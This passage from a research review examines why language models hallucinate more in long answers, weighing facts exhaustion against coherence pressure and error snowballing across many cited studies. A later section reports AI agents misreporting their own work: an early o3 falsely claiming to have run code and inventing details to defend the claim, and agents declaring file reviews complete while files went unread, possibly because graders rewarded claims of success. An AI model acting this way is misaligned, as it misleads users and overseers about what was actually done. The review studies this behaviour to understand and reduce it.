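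Preferring the larger community isn't necessarily an illusion, because 26 reports are better evidence than 13. The researchers partly addressed this by lowering the larger community's share of good behaviour to 16 of 24, and GPT-5.2 still chose it 69% of the time. But that share, 67%, is only slightly below the smaller community's 69%, and a cautious person might also have chosen the community they knew more about.

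Mai and colleagues found ways to reduce the effect. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average rating for the stories, but it stayed 11% above the human average. In three smaller models, they also adjusted the internal features that had changed most when a prompt reminded the model to consider uncertainty. This lowered the Llama model's rating from 5.94 to 4.48 and reduced the quality of its answers by about 5%.

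These results separate false connections from missing facts better than the studies of long texts do, because the stories gave every event and left only the connection in doubt. But the researchers asked about the connection, so the results don't show how often a model would suggest one unprompted. The choice of 4 as the correct rating is also debatable. In the second story, the families of three rival company owners stay at the same guesthouse, and all three companies then raise their prices sharply. Many sensible readers would suspect that the owners had agreed to the increases.

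### The same facts as a list and as prose

Asking for the same facts in two formats would test the hypothesis more directly than sorting errors afterwards, but none of the studies above did this. Miyai and colleagues did nearly the reverse, changing how much the agent knew while keeping the required sections the same.

Researchers could first ask a model separate questions about a person to find out which facts it answers correctly. They could then request a dated list of those facts in one conversation and a connected life story in another. Checkers would compare the facts that appear in both, then judge the connections that appear only in the story.

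Suppose the list contains 10 facts about Lind and the story contains the same 10 plus 6 connections. If 1 of the 10 facts is wrong in each version but 3 of the 6 connections have no support, the list has 1 error and the story has 4, with all the extra errors in the connections. If instead 3 of the 10 facts are wrong in the story, the model may have changed facts to make them fit, or the longer task may have made the model less accurate. A list with 6 additional facts would help distinguish these explanations, because it would be about as long as the story but wouldn't need any connections.

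The experiment would also need a second kind of life story, written from a prompt that instructs the model to connect events only where it has learned the connection. If the unsupported reasons disappeared while the text still read as prose, their cause would be the demand for a connection rather than the prose format. If they remained, the model might be unable to distinguish the connections it has learned from those it invents, or the patterns it learned from other biographies might outweigh the instruction.

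## Why do longer answers contain more errors?

A long answer makes more claims than a short one, so it would contain more errors even if every claim were equally reliable. But in some experiments the share of false claims also rises with length. One possible explanation is facts exhaustion, the idea that the model runs out of reliable knowledge. Another is coherence pressure.

### More claims or worse claims?

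*HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found hallucinations in 35% of answers between 173 and 413 characters long and in 97% of those with at least 1,881. This could happen even if individual claims were equally accurate in short and long answers, because longer answers usually make more claims. If every claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, 40% of answers with 10 claims would contain an error, as would 92% of answers with 50.

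Errors may also make answers longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that two small models' wrong answers to factual questions tended to be longer than their right ones. The researchers suggest that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, but they didn't test this. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, which may explain some of the difference, since a polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date.

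Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the length themselves. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise, neutral and verbose answers written from the same documents. The concise answers scored highest for faithfulness, but after a statistical adjustment for length they scored lowest, at 0.714 against 0.824 for the verbose answers. The adjustment is debatable because the three conditions were meant to differ mainly in length. The sample was also small, with only 50 answers per condition.

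### GPT-4o's biographies at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people named in FActScore, varying only the requested length, from about 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. They checked the claims with BAFE. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

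The added text is less reliable than these averages suggest. Suppose that claims are evenly spread and that a 500-word biography opens with 100 words as accurate as a 100-word biography. The opening then has an error rate of 5.5% and the whole text 9.5%, so the remaining 400 words must have a rate of

(500 × 9.5% − 100 × 5.5%) / 400 = 10.5%

The same calculation gives 10.1% for the second hundred words and 10.6% for the last 300. On these assumptions, reliability drops early and then hardly changes. Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits this pattern. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything after the first. An opening such as "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" contains the safest facts about a person. GPT-4o seems to have used its few safest facts almost at once, rather than gradually running out of facts it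 knew.

Some of the decline may come from the checker. Longer biographies contain more obscure details, and a true but obscure detail is harder to find on Wikipedia or with a single search.

### Three explanations and their tests

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all on biographies: error propagation, long context and facts exhaustion.

In error propagation, early mistakes lead to later ones. The researchers gave each supported claim the value 0 and each unsupported claim the value 1, then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how closely a claim's value is related to that of the claim k places later:

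r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

Here x_t is the value of claim t, and m is the average value in that biography. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to 0 for claims further apart.

With an overall error rate of 9.5%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is false about twice as often after a false claim (19%) as after a true one (9%). But the first error may not have caused the second. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and a model with little information about an event may get both its date and its place wrong.

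The researchers therefore also falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false birth date in the opening barely affected the rest of the biography. This may have been a weak test, though, because little in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born. An invented quarrel would give the model more to build on.

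The long-context explanation is that a model becomes less accurate as it has more earlier text to take into account. To test it, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied in length, while the second always covered the career in about 200 words. They measured precision only in the career section. It fell from 92.50% to 92.26% as the section on early life grew from about 100 words to 400, and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% as the section on personal life grew.

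This result also suggests that coherence pressure doesn't cause many errors, at least within a few hundred words. A longer first section gives the career section more text to agree with, but the career section's precision didn't fall.

In other tasks, length alone can reduce accuracy. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models translate DNA sequences by a fixed rule that swaps A with T and C with G. This task requires no factual knowledge beyond the rule. Accuracy still fell as the output grew, even when the researchers controlled for earlier errors, and 95% of that fall came within the first 67 letters. Earlier errors had a larger effect than length. But a model translating a sequence has to keep its place in a long string made up of only four letters, and a model writing a biography doesn't have that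 problem.

To test facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues kept every answer at about 400 words and varied how many topics it covered. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about their career. In the other, it split each answer equally between the two topics. It wrote two of these split answers, one starting with each topic, so that both conditions produced about 400 words on each topic.

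| Topics | Precision with one topic per answer | Precision with two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

Career and personal life, the remaining pair, showed a similar gain. Answer length can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both conditions. But the answers on two topics spent 200 words on each, so the test compares 200 words on a topic with 400. It shows that accuracy falls as a model goes further into one topic, but not that the model's knowledge had run out, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they could not observe directly.

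One of their own examples points to a different problem, in which the model changes a detail it has already given rather than running out of material. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates his time as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version says he took up the post in 2009, which the researchers marked as an error.

The three tests used one model, one kind of text, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The results may not hold for a model that samples its tokens at random or follows length instructions less closely.

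### Wrong in a long answer, right in a short one

The Kakru example is not unusual. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models with five questions on each of 600 topics, asked once separately and once as a single request. For the Punic Wars, the questions included when the first war took place and who commanded Carthage in the second. Nearly every model got more answers right when asked the questions separately.

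Some errors in long answers are failures to retrieve a known fact, perhaps because the model has several things to deal with at once. The model got some answers right alone but wrong in combination, so it had the facts, and facts exhaustion can't explain these errors. A demand for extra detail can't explain them either, because the request listed exactly what to include.

In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. This decline is harder to interpret because the later questions may be more difficult in themselves. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the easiest. Shuffling the questions would separate the effect of position from the effect of difficulty.

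Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The next answer was correct 57% of the time after four correct answers and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. The researchers see this as one answer affecting the next, but the runs could also reflect differences between topics. Half of the topics came from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones, so a model that has just answered four questions correctly is probably dealing with a familiar topic.

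### Invented objects in image descriptions

Large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take images as well as text, also tend to invent objects towards the end of a long description. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that the underlying causes are coherence and completeness, not length. Coherence here means staying consistent with the earlier text without repeating it, and completeness means giving a full and well-formed description even when the model has recognised too little to fill one.

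Researchers tested three older models on 500 photographs and recorded where in each description invented objects appeared. When they cropped the photographs to a central square about a third of the original area, invented objects appeared earlier. The same happened when they put two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. The more such sentences they added, the earlier the invented objects appeared.

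These results are evidence against the idea that errors simply build up with length, but not against facts exhaustion. A cropped picture has fewer objects to name, and a prompt that already mentions some of them leaves fewer for the answer. Zheng, Qian and colleagues themselves attribute the shift to there being less content left to describe. Their account is closer to that of Zhao and colleagues than their conclusions suggest, because in both the model uses up the content it has and then invents more. The measure also records where the inventions appear, not how many there are.

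The same invented objects tended to appear in several answers about a picture. The researchers used five different prompts to get descriptions of each picture, and only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in a single answer. Because this figure counts mentions, it gives extra weight to repeated objects. If three objects appeared in one answer each, one appeared in two and one appeared in all five, only 30% of the 10 mentions would be of one-off objects, even though three of the five objects were one-offs. Still, the inventions were clearly not random. They depended on the picture, much as an invented quarrel depends on the rival firm that Marta Lind went on to found. This helps to explain which detail a model adds, but not why it adds one.

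Zheng, Qian and colleagues then used their hypothesis to reduce the errors, with a method called HalTrapper:

1. Induce. When the model is ready to end its description, the program replaces the end marker with "There is also", so that the model has to name another object. It also asks the model what might lie outside the frame.
2. Detect. For each object in the description, the program looks at the model's attention, which shows how heavily the model draws on each part of the picture. Attention tends to be focused for real objects, and scattered in similar ways for invented ones. An object becomes a suspect if its pattern resembles that of the forced object, or if the model repeatedly imagines it outside the frame.
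3. Suppress. The model describes the picture again while the program lowers the scores of the suspects.

The last step calculates each token's score twice, once normally (s) and once with the list of suspects added to the input (s′):

new score = (1 + α)s − αs′

The researchers set α to 1. If "fork" scores 3 normally and 5 when it is on the list, its new score is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. A word that scores 3 both times stays at 3.

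When the model LLaVA 1.5 used greedy decoding, the method reduced the share of its descriptions that contained an invented object from 52.2% to 41.6%. The descriptions stayed about the same length on average and mentioned almost as many of the real objects as before, so a model can invent fewer objects without writing shorter descriptions. The improvement also suggests that objects invented under pressure resemble those the model invents by itself, though it doesn't prove that they have the same cause.

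### Late errors in long summaries

When a model summarises a document, its input contains the facts it needs. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models write summaries up to 30% as long as the source. They divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Wikipedia texts of about 7,000 tokens.

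| Model and method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summarising in pieces | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Facts exhaustion is a poor explanation for Llama's late drop, because a source several times longer than the summary should still contain unused material. The drop also isn't typical of summaries in general, since support in human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end.

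Yang and colleagues found that Llama's attention had shifted towards its own summary by the last sentence, while Mistral's stayed about the same. That would fit coherence pressure, since a model guided by its own text rather than the source might write an ending that fits the summary but that the source doesn't support. But the comparison covers only two models, and other differences between them could explain the scores.

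When Llama summarised sections of the source separately and then merged the results, most of the late drop disappeared. As in Zhao and colleagues' test with two topics, the model did better when it wrote less about each part.

### Contradictions near the middle of long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, looked for a different kind of error, contradictions within a story. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to find the contradictions, such as a patient named Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. GPT-5's stories averaged about 0.1 contradictions per 10,000 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's about 0.5.

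If Marta Lind were a character in a novel, the sentence "Lind left Halden in 1991 after a quarrel" could not be false by itself. It would become an error only if another chapter had her leave in 1993. In a biography, an invented quarrel is an error from the start, even if every later chapter agrees with it. Facts exhaustion therefore doesn't apply to most fiction, because the model is free to make up new material. Coherence pressure should make contradictions rarer, since a contradiction is a failure of consistency. (A few of the benchmark's errors do depend on outside facts, such as a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone.)

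The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length, so longer stories had more of them but not many more per page. This is a better result than it seems, because doubling a story from 20 statements to 40 roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could contradict each other, from 190 to 780.

Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through. The average positions they give for seven types of error are mostly earlier, from 12% for confusions of narrative perspective to 49% for contradictory dates. A contradiction needs an earlier statement to contradict, so few should appear near the beginning. If the two clashing statements fell at random points, the later one would come two-thirds of the way through on average. The contradictions they found come sooner than that, but the checker may have missed some of the later ones. In a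 test with 1,000 planted errors, it found 55% (two professional writers found 17%).

Errors in the middle of stories are compatible with late errors in biographies and summaries because they are different kinds of error. The story errors are inconsistencies with details the model invented earlier, while the errors in biographies and summaries are departures from the facts.

### Why doesn't the model stop?

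Facts exhaustion explains why a model's next claim is likely to be wrong, but not why the model makes the claim. A model that knows ten facts about Lind could instead write 120 words and stop, or add that little else is known.

Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o how many words to write, and Zheng, Qian and colleagues asked for other details. These explicit requests can explain the additional text without assuming that models also tend to add material to make a better story.

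Models sometimes add material unasked. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models edit physicians' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original was shorter than 200 characters, the edited version contained on average 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. When the original was over 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. The researchers think the models treated short replies as incomplete.

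The added facts were often unsupported. Mistral's precision fell from 0.88 for long replies to 0.65 for short ones, and other models showed smaller drops. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to short replies, but its precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. A tendency to complete texts, if that explains the added facts, therefore doesn't necessarily produce false statements. Short replies also give the model less information to work with, and the study doesn't separate the effect of this from the effect of the tendency.

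On this view, facts exhaustion is a condition under which coherence pressure does harm. The model has run out of reliable material, and the expected shape of the text keeps it writing. But the two explanations differ on when a model will invent details. If exhaustion were the only cause, a model would invent nothing while it still had reliable facts to use. Coherence pressure predicts that it might invent Lind's quarrel in a 100-word biography with thirty known dates still unused, because another date doesn't explain why she left.

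About 5.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's short biographies had no support, even though the longer versions show that the model had plenty of other, mostly accurate material. This suggests that some errors came before the model's knowledge ran out. An easy first test would be to sort these errors into wrong dates and invented reasons.

The model may have run out of reasons even if it still had dates left, and in Lind's case it had no reasons to begin with. But this supports facts exhaustion only if the text needed a reason at that point, which is the coherence pressure explanation.

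### An experiment to separate them

Miyai and colleagues varied only what the model knew, and Usman varied only what the form required. A single experiment would have to vary both to separate facts exhaustion from coherence pressure.

Researchers could invent people, so that no model's training data describes them, and give a model either 10 or 40 dated facts about each person without saying why anything happened. They would then ask the model for a list or a life story, sometimes setting a fixed length and sometimes letting it stop when the facts run out.

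| Facts supplied | Request | Facts exhaustion alone predicts | Coherence pressure predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | List of 20 entries | No inventions | No inventions |
| 40 | Life story of about the same length | No inventions | Invented reasons |
| 10 | List of 20 entries | Invented entries | Invented entries |
| 10 | List of any length | A list that stops at 10 | A list that stops at 10 |
| 10 | Life story of any length | A short story with no inventions | Invented reasons |

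The two life stories would test whether a shortage of facts or the requested length causes the model to invent reasons. If the model invented reasons with 40 facts, a general shortage of facts could not be the cause. If it invented them with 10 facts and permission to stop, the requested length could not be the cause either. If it invented more reasons with 10 facts than with 40, it would be showing both effects.

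Copying facts from a prompt is easier than recalling them, so the researchers should also run a version of the experiment in which they first train a model on the facts and check which ones it has learned. Without that check, a date the model knows but gets wrong in a long answer, like those Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found, would look like an invention.

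## Does one invented detail lead to another?

If a model invents a quarrel to explain why Marta Lind left her job, it may go on to invent what the quarrel was about, an effect called snowballing. The model may contain information showing that the later claims are false but write them anyway because they fit the story, or it may lack that information.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

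In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. They chose questions that a model would struggle to answer in one step, and where a wrong answer would need a justification that is easy to check.

| Example question | Right answer throughout the set | GPT-4's false justification |
|---|---|---|
| Is 9677 a prime number? | Yes | 13 × 745 = 9677 |
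| Did any US senator represent New Hampshire and attend the University of Pennsylvania? | No | John P. Hale did (he attended Bowdoin) |
| Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can you get from city B to city E? | No | A route with a flight from K to G, which is not on the list |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.87% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. Both models followed every wrong answer with a justification.

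The researchers then asked the same model about each false justification in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. GPT-4 correctly answered, for example, that 13 does not divide 9677. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. Zhang and colleagues argue that once the text contains "No", a coherent explanation has to support it.

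The accuracy figures are not general error rates, because every question in a set has the same right answer, and a model that tends to open with the wrong word will fail nearly all of them. The recognition rates are more convincing. The right reply to the follow-up question was usually "no", so a model that says "no" to everything would score well, but GPT-4 had wrongly said "yes" to most of the original questions about senators and flights.

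When prompted to think step by step, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. This suggests that answering too early caused most of the original errors. Many current models reason before they answer, so they should avoid most of these mistakes. But about 95% of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong after reasoning included a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

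These questions also leave a model with unusually few options. Once it has called a prime number composite, no true factorisation exists, so it must take back its answer, stop or invent factors. GPT-4 did occasionally take back its answer. A model writing about Lind, however, can leave out the reason for her departure and go on to the next date.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues tested whether later errors disappear when someone corrects the first one. They asked three models 200 obscure questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Of the 600 answers, 128 contained a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. They removed 17 in which the model had hedged or refused, leaving 111.

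Suppose a model answers that Lind founded her firm in Norrby, in a disused shipyard, and won an engineering prize the same year. The right town is Ekstad. The researchers would cut the answer off just before "Norrby" and try two replacements, then ask the question afresh:

- They insert "Ekstad" and let the model continue.
- They insert a different wrong town and let the model continue.
- They ask in a new conversation where Lind founded her firm.

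Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one such claim. It leaves out five answers in which the model refused to continue from the correct fact.

| Model | Answers | Original answer | With the correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-2-7B | 69 | 94.2% | 50.7% |
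| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 100% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18 | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| All three | 106 | 92.5% | 48.1% |

The average number of later errors per answer fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The continuations were about as long as before, so the models didn't improve by writing less. Qwen still built on its mistakes, even though it reasons before it answers.

Substituting the correct fact did not help more than substituting another wrong one. It should have helped more if the models had the right information and produced falsehoods only to stay consistent. In the 97 cases where the model continued from both replacements, errors followed the correct fact 45.4% of the time and the new wrong fact 39.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the correct fact could lower the error rate by at most about 5 percentage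 points compared with the wrong one. Qwen made errors in 3 of 14 answers with the correct fact and 7 of 14 with the wrong one, but that is too few answers to mean much.

When the researchers asked the questions afresh, the models got 2 of the 111 right. They had almost no correct answers to suppress.

Sadi and colleagues leave open two explanations for the drop from 92.5% to 48.1%. One is that the later details depended on the original fact, so any replacement removes them. The disused shipyard belongs to the story about Norrby, so it disappears when the town changes, whether or not the new town is right. The other is that some of the later errors never depended on the first. The model might have invented the engineering prize even without the first error, and written something else only because the preceding words changed.

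The way the researchers chose the answers makes the second reading more plausible. They kept only answers in which a wrong fact had already led to further claims, and nearly all of these contained later errors, so almost any change would tend to reduce the errors. The experiment needs another comparison, in which the model generates several random continuations from its own wrong fact. If errors stayed near 92.5%, the drop would be due to the replacement, but if they fell to about half, the selection of answers would explain it.

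Sadi and colleagues also studied errors that come from someone else. They placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in a text of 9 or 31 lines and asked models about it. They again compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which use a state-space design instead. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 trials, and the largest Mamba model in 566. Pythia usually repeated it even when it had answered correctly without the text, so earlier text can override knowledge. But under the worked examples in the prompt, the models were supposed to answer only from the text, so those that repeated the falsehood were following the prompt. The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants.

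In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise added flawed or irrelevant passages to prompts over 15 rounds, and small models' measured error rates rose. Their detector counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a name or number missing from the reference answers, so it could also flag correct answers. As with the planted statements, researchers supplied the passages, so neither experiment shows how a model treats its own mistakes.

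### Why did a false birth date do so little?

If an error mainly affects the claims that depend on it, snowballing is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a falsified first sentence barely affected the rest of a biography. The shipyard depends on the town, but Lind's schooling and later awards don't, and hardly anything depends on an exact birth date.

Averages can also hide a small effect. If one biography in five gained a single extra false claim among 50, average precision would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues measured all the claims after the first sentence in ordinary biographies, whereas Sadi and colleagues selected answers that already contained an elaborated error. The biographies therefore better show how much damage an early error does on average, while the selected answers better show what happens when a model builds on one.

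*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a stronger link between neighbouring claims. Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models answer open-ended questions and a Claude model check their claims by searching the web. In the largest model compared, which had 8 billion parameters, 29% of claims that came after a supported claim were unsupported, rising to about 50% after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest model, the figures were 74% and about 80%, a ratio of 1.08.

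Larger models made fewer errors in Chakrabarti's paper, although its title could suggest the opposite. But the extra risk after an error was higher in larger models, rising from about 6 percentage points to 21. GPT-4o's biographies had a similar pattern, and there too a shared gap in knowledge could explain neighbouring errors. Chakrabarti tried to allow for difficult topics by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but a gap in knowledge can also cover just one part of an answer, such as a person's childhood.

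He therefore also changed the models' probabilities while they were writing. A stronger model, which he calls an oracle, calculated its own probability for each possible next token x. The disagreement between the two models is

d(x) = log P(x, model) − log P(x, oracle)

Where the two models diverged sharply, the program lowered the probability of tokens whose d(x) was far from the average, while keeping the average unchanged. In the best setting for each model, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. Applying the change only between one unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors.

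The later errors were therefore avoidable even after the first one was in the text. But the oracle's probabilities determined which tokens became less likely, so some of its knowledge may have entered the answer. Chakrabarti argues that keeping the average disagreement fixed rules out this explanation. Fixing the average limits how much the oracle can steer the answer, but it doesn't show that the smaller model already knew enough to avoid the errors.

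The four main experiments can detect different things.

| Study | What the researchers did | What they could detect | What they could not tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Asked about each false justification separately | Claims that a model makes in one place and rejects in another | Consistency in general and the pressure of an early yes or no |
| Sadi and colleagues | Replaced the first wrong fact | Whether later errors change with it | Elaborations and independent inventions |
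| Zhao and colleagues | Falsified the first sentence | A broad fall in accuracy | A few elaborations and none |
| Chakrabarti | Compared neighbouring claims and adjusted probabilities | Runs of errors, and whether they can be interrupted | A lasting effect of the first error and a gap in knowledge |

Annotators could settle much of this by marking whether each later error would still make sense without the first. The engineering prize would, but the shipyard in Norrby might not. Annotators would also need to judge the true claims the same way, because a model could elaborate on an error with details that happen to be true.

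Elaboration also makes an error harder to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false figures through four stages, with each AI agent passing its work to the next. A false figure began as a number that a program could compare with a reference value and ended inside an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points along the way. Using the same checking tools between stages, instead of only at the end, reduced the share of surviving errors by 42.2 points. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, while they were still plain numbers.

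### Models that invent their own work

Some false claims are about what the model has just done. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research group Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned this, the model defended the claim by inventing more details, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code. The defence is a clear case of snowballing, but the first claim needs another explanation because nothing false came before it.

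Newer models do run code and open files, but they still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code for a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in all at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's records. A Claude model then compared the agent's final report with the list of files the agent had read.

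The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. The table shows five of the models, each with 100 reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
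| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

The researchers had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

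These errors are hard to explain as missing knowledge, because the text the agent is continuing usually includes a record of which files it opened. Some agents had delegated work to other agents and may have repeated those agents' false reports. But Opus 5 doesn't seem to delegate unless asked, and it still misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

Consistency with earlier text is a poor explanation too. An agent that kept its report consistent with its own record would admit that it hadn't read everything. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so the record seems to have had little influence on the claim. The user's request for a full review is a better explanation, because reviewers who report a full review usually say they read everything.

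Training could produce the same behaviour even if coherence played no part. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees a convincing report, but not the work behind it, may reward the model for claiming to have finished. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them and never had to learn the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. They didn't test either explanation. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reduced these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% of incomplete reviews were still misleading.

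Smyth and colleagues designed their five tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these percentages don't show how often it occurs in everyday use. But developers do encounter it in real work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. Problems became less common overall between 2024 and 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of them. The analysis misses any false report that the developer believed.

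*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found agents misreporting their actions in 679 cases, or 10.3% of the failures users described. One user learned that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Invented references were much rarer, at 0.8%. People who post about failures are not a random sample, so these figures show that the problem occurs but not how often.

A model may be more honest in a separate report on its answer than in the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to say when it had broken instructions or taken shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account of that work, gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%. It confessed to about 93% of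 its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had not hallucinated.

Such an admission resembles GPT-4's rejection of its own false factors, since both come after the answer and are not part of it. However, a model doesn't need to know the right answer to recognise that it guessed. Whether it registers doubt while writing is a separate question.

### Does consistency override knowledge or fill a gap?

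*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusions" for wrong answers that the model corrects for at least one rewording of the question, and reserves "confabulations" for those it never corrects. A semantic illusion suggests that the model had the knowledge but didn't use it, though the correct answer could also be a lucky guess.

By this test, most of the false justifications that Zhang and colleagues collected came from overridden knowledge. The models immediately answered questions that they could have worked out in steps, and the knowledge they overrode was easy to retrieve, such as whether 13 divides 9677. In the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, the later claims mostly filled a gap in the models' knowledge, because the models almost never knew the right answers to these obscure questions. The researchers asked each question afresh only once, so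 a different wording might have produced a few more right answers.

Invented details in a biography of an obscure person are probably closer to the second case. If a model never learned why Lind left Halden, it doesn't override a known reason when it writes about a quarrel. But the quarrel could still override something the model does know later in the text. For example, if the model has learned that Lind's old employer invested in her new firm, it might leave out the investment after describing a bitter quarrel, or say that a rival invested instead.

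Nobody has yet shown how often this happens in long factual texts. Sadi and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with questions that each model answers correctly when asked them separately. If the correct fact then prevented more later errors than a second wrong one, the first mistake would have been keeping the model from using information it had. If both again prevented errors equally well, the models would be elaborating on whatever the text already contained.

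## Does the model register that it is inventing?

When a model invents a detail, such as that Marta Lind left Halden after a quarrel, its internal activity may differ from when it writes a date it has learned. If so, missing information alone can't explain the invention, because the activity would also contain a signal that the information was missing. Pressure to keep the text coherent could stop that signal from changing what the model writes, and so could training that rewards guessing.

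Here, a model "registers" an invention if researchers could detect the invention from the model's activity or behaviour. The term does not imply awareness. GPT-4's rejection of its own false factors isn't enough to show that it registered them as inventions when it produced them, because the rejection came later, in a new conversation.

### Familiar names and the decision to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or decline. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses, then tested these by strengthening or weakening the features in the original model.

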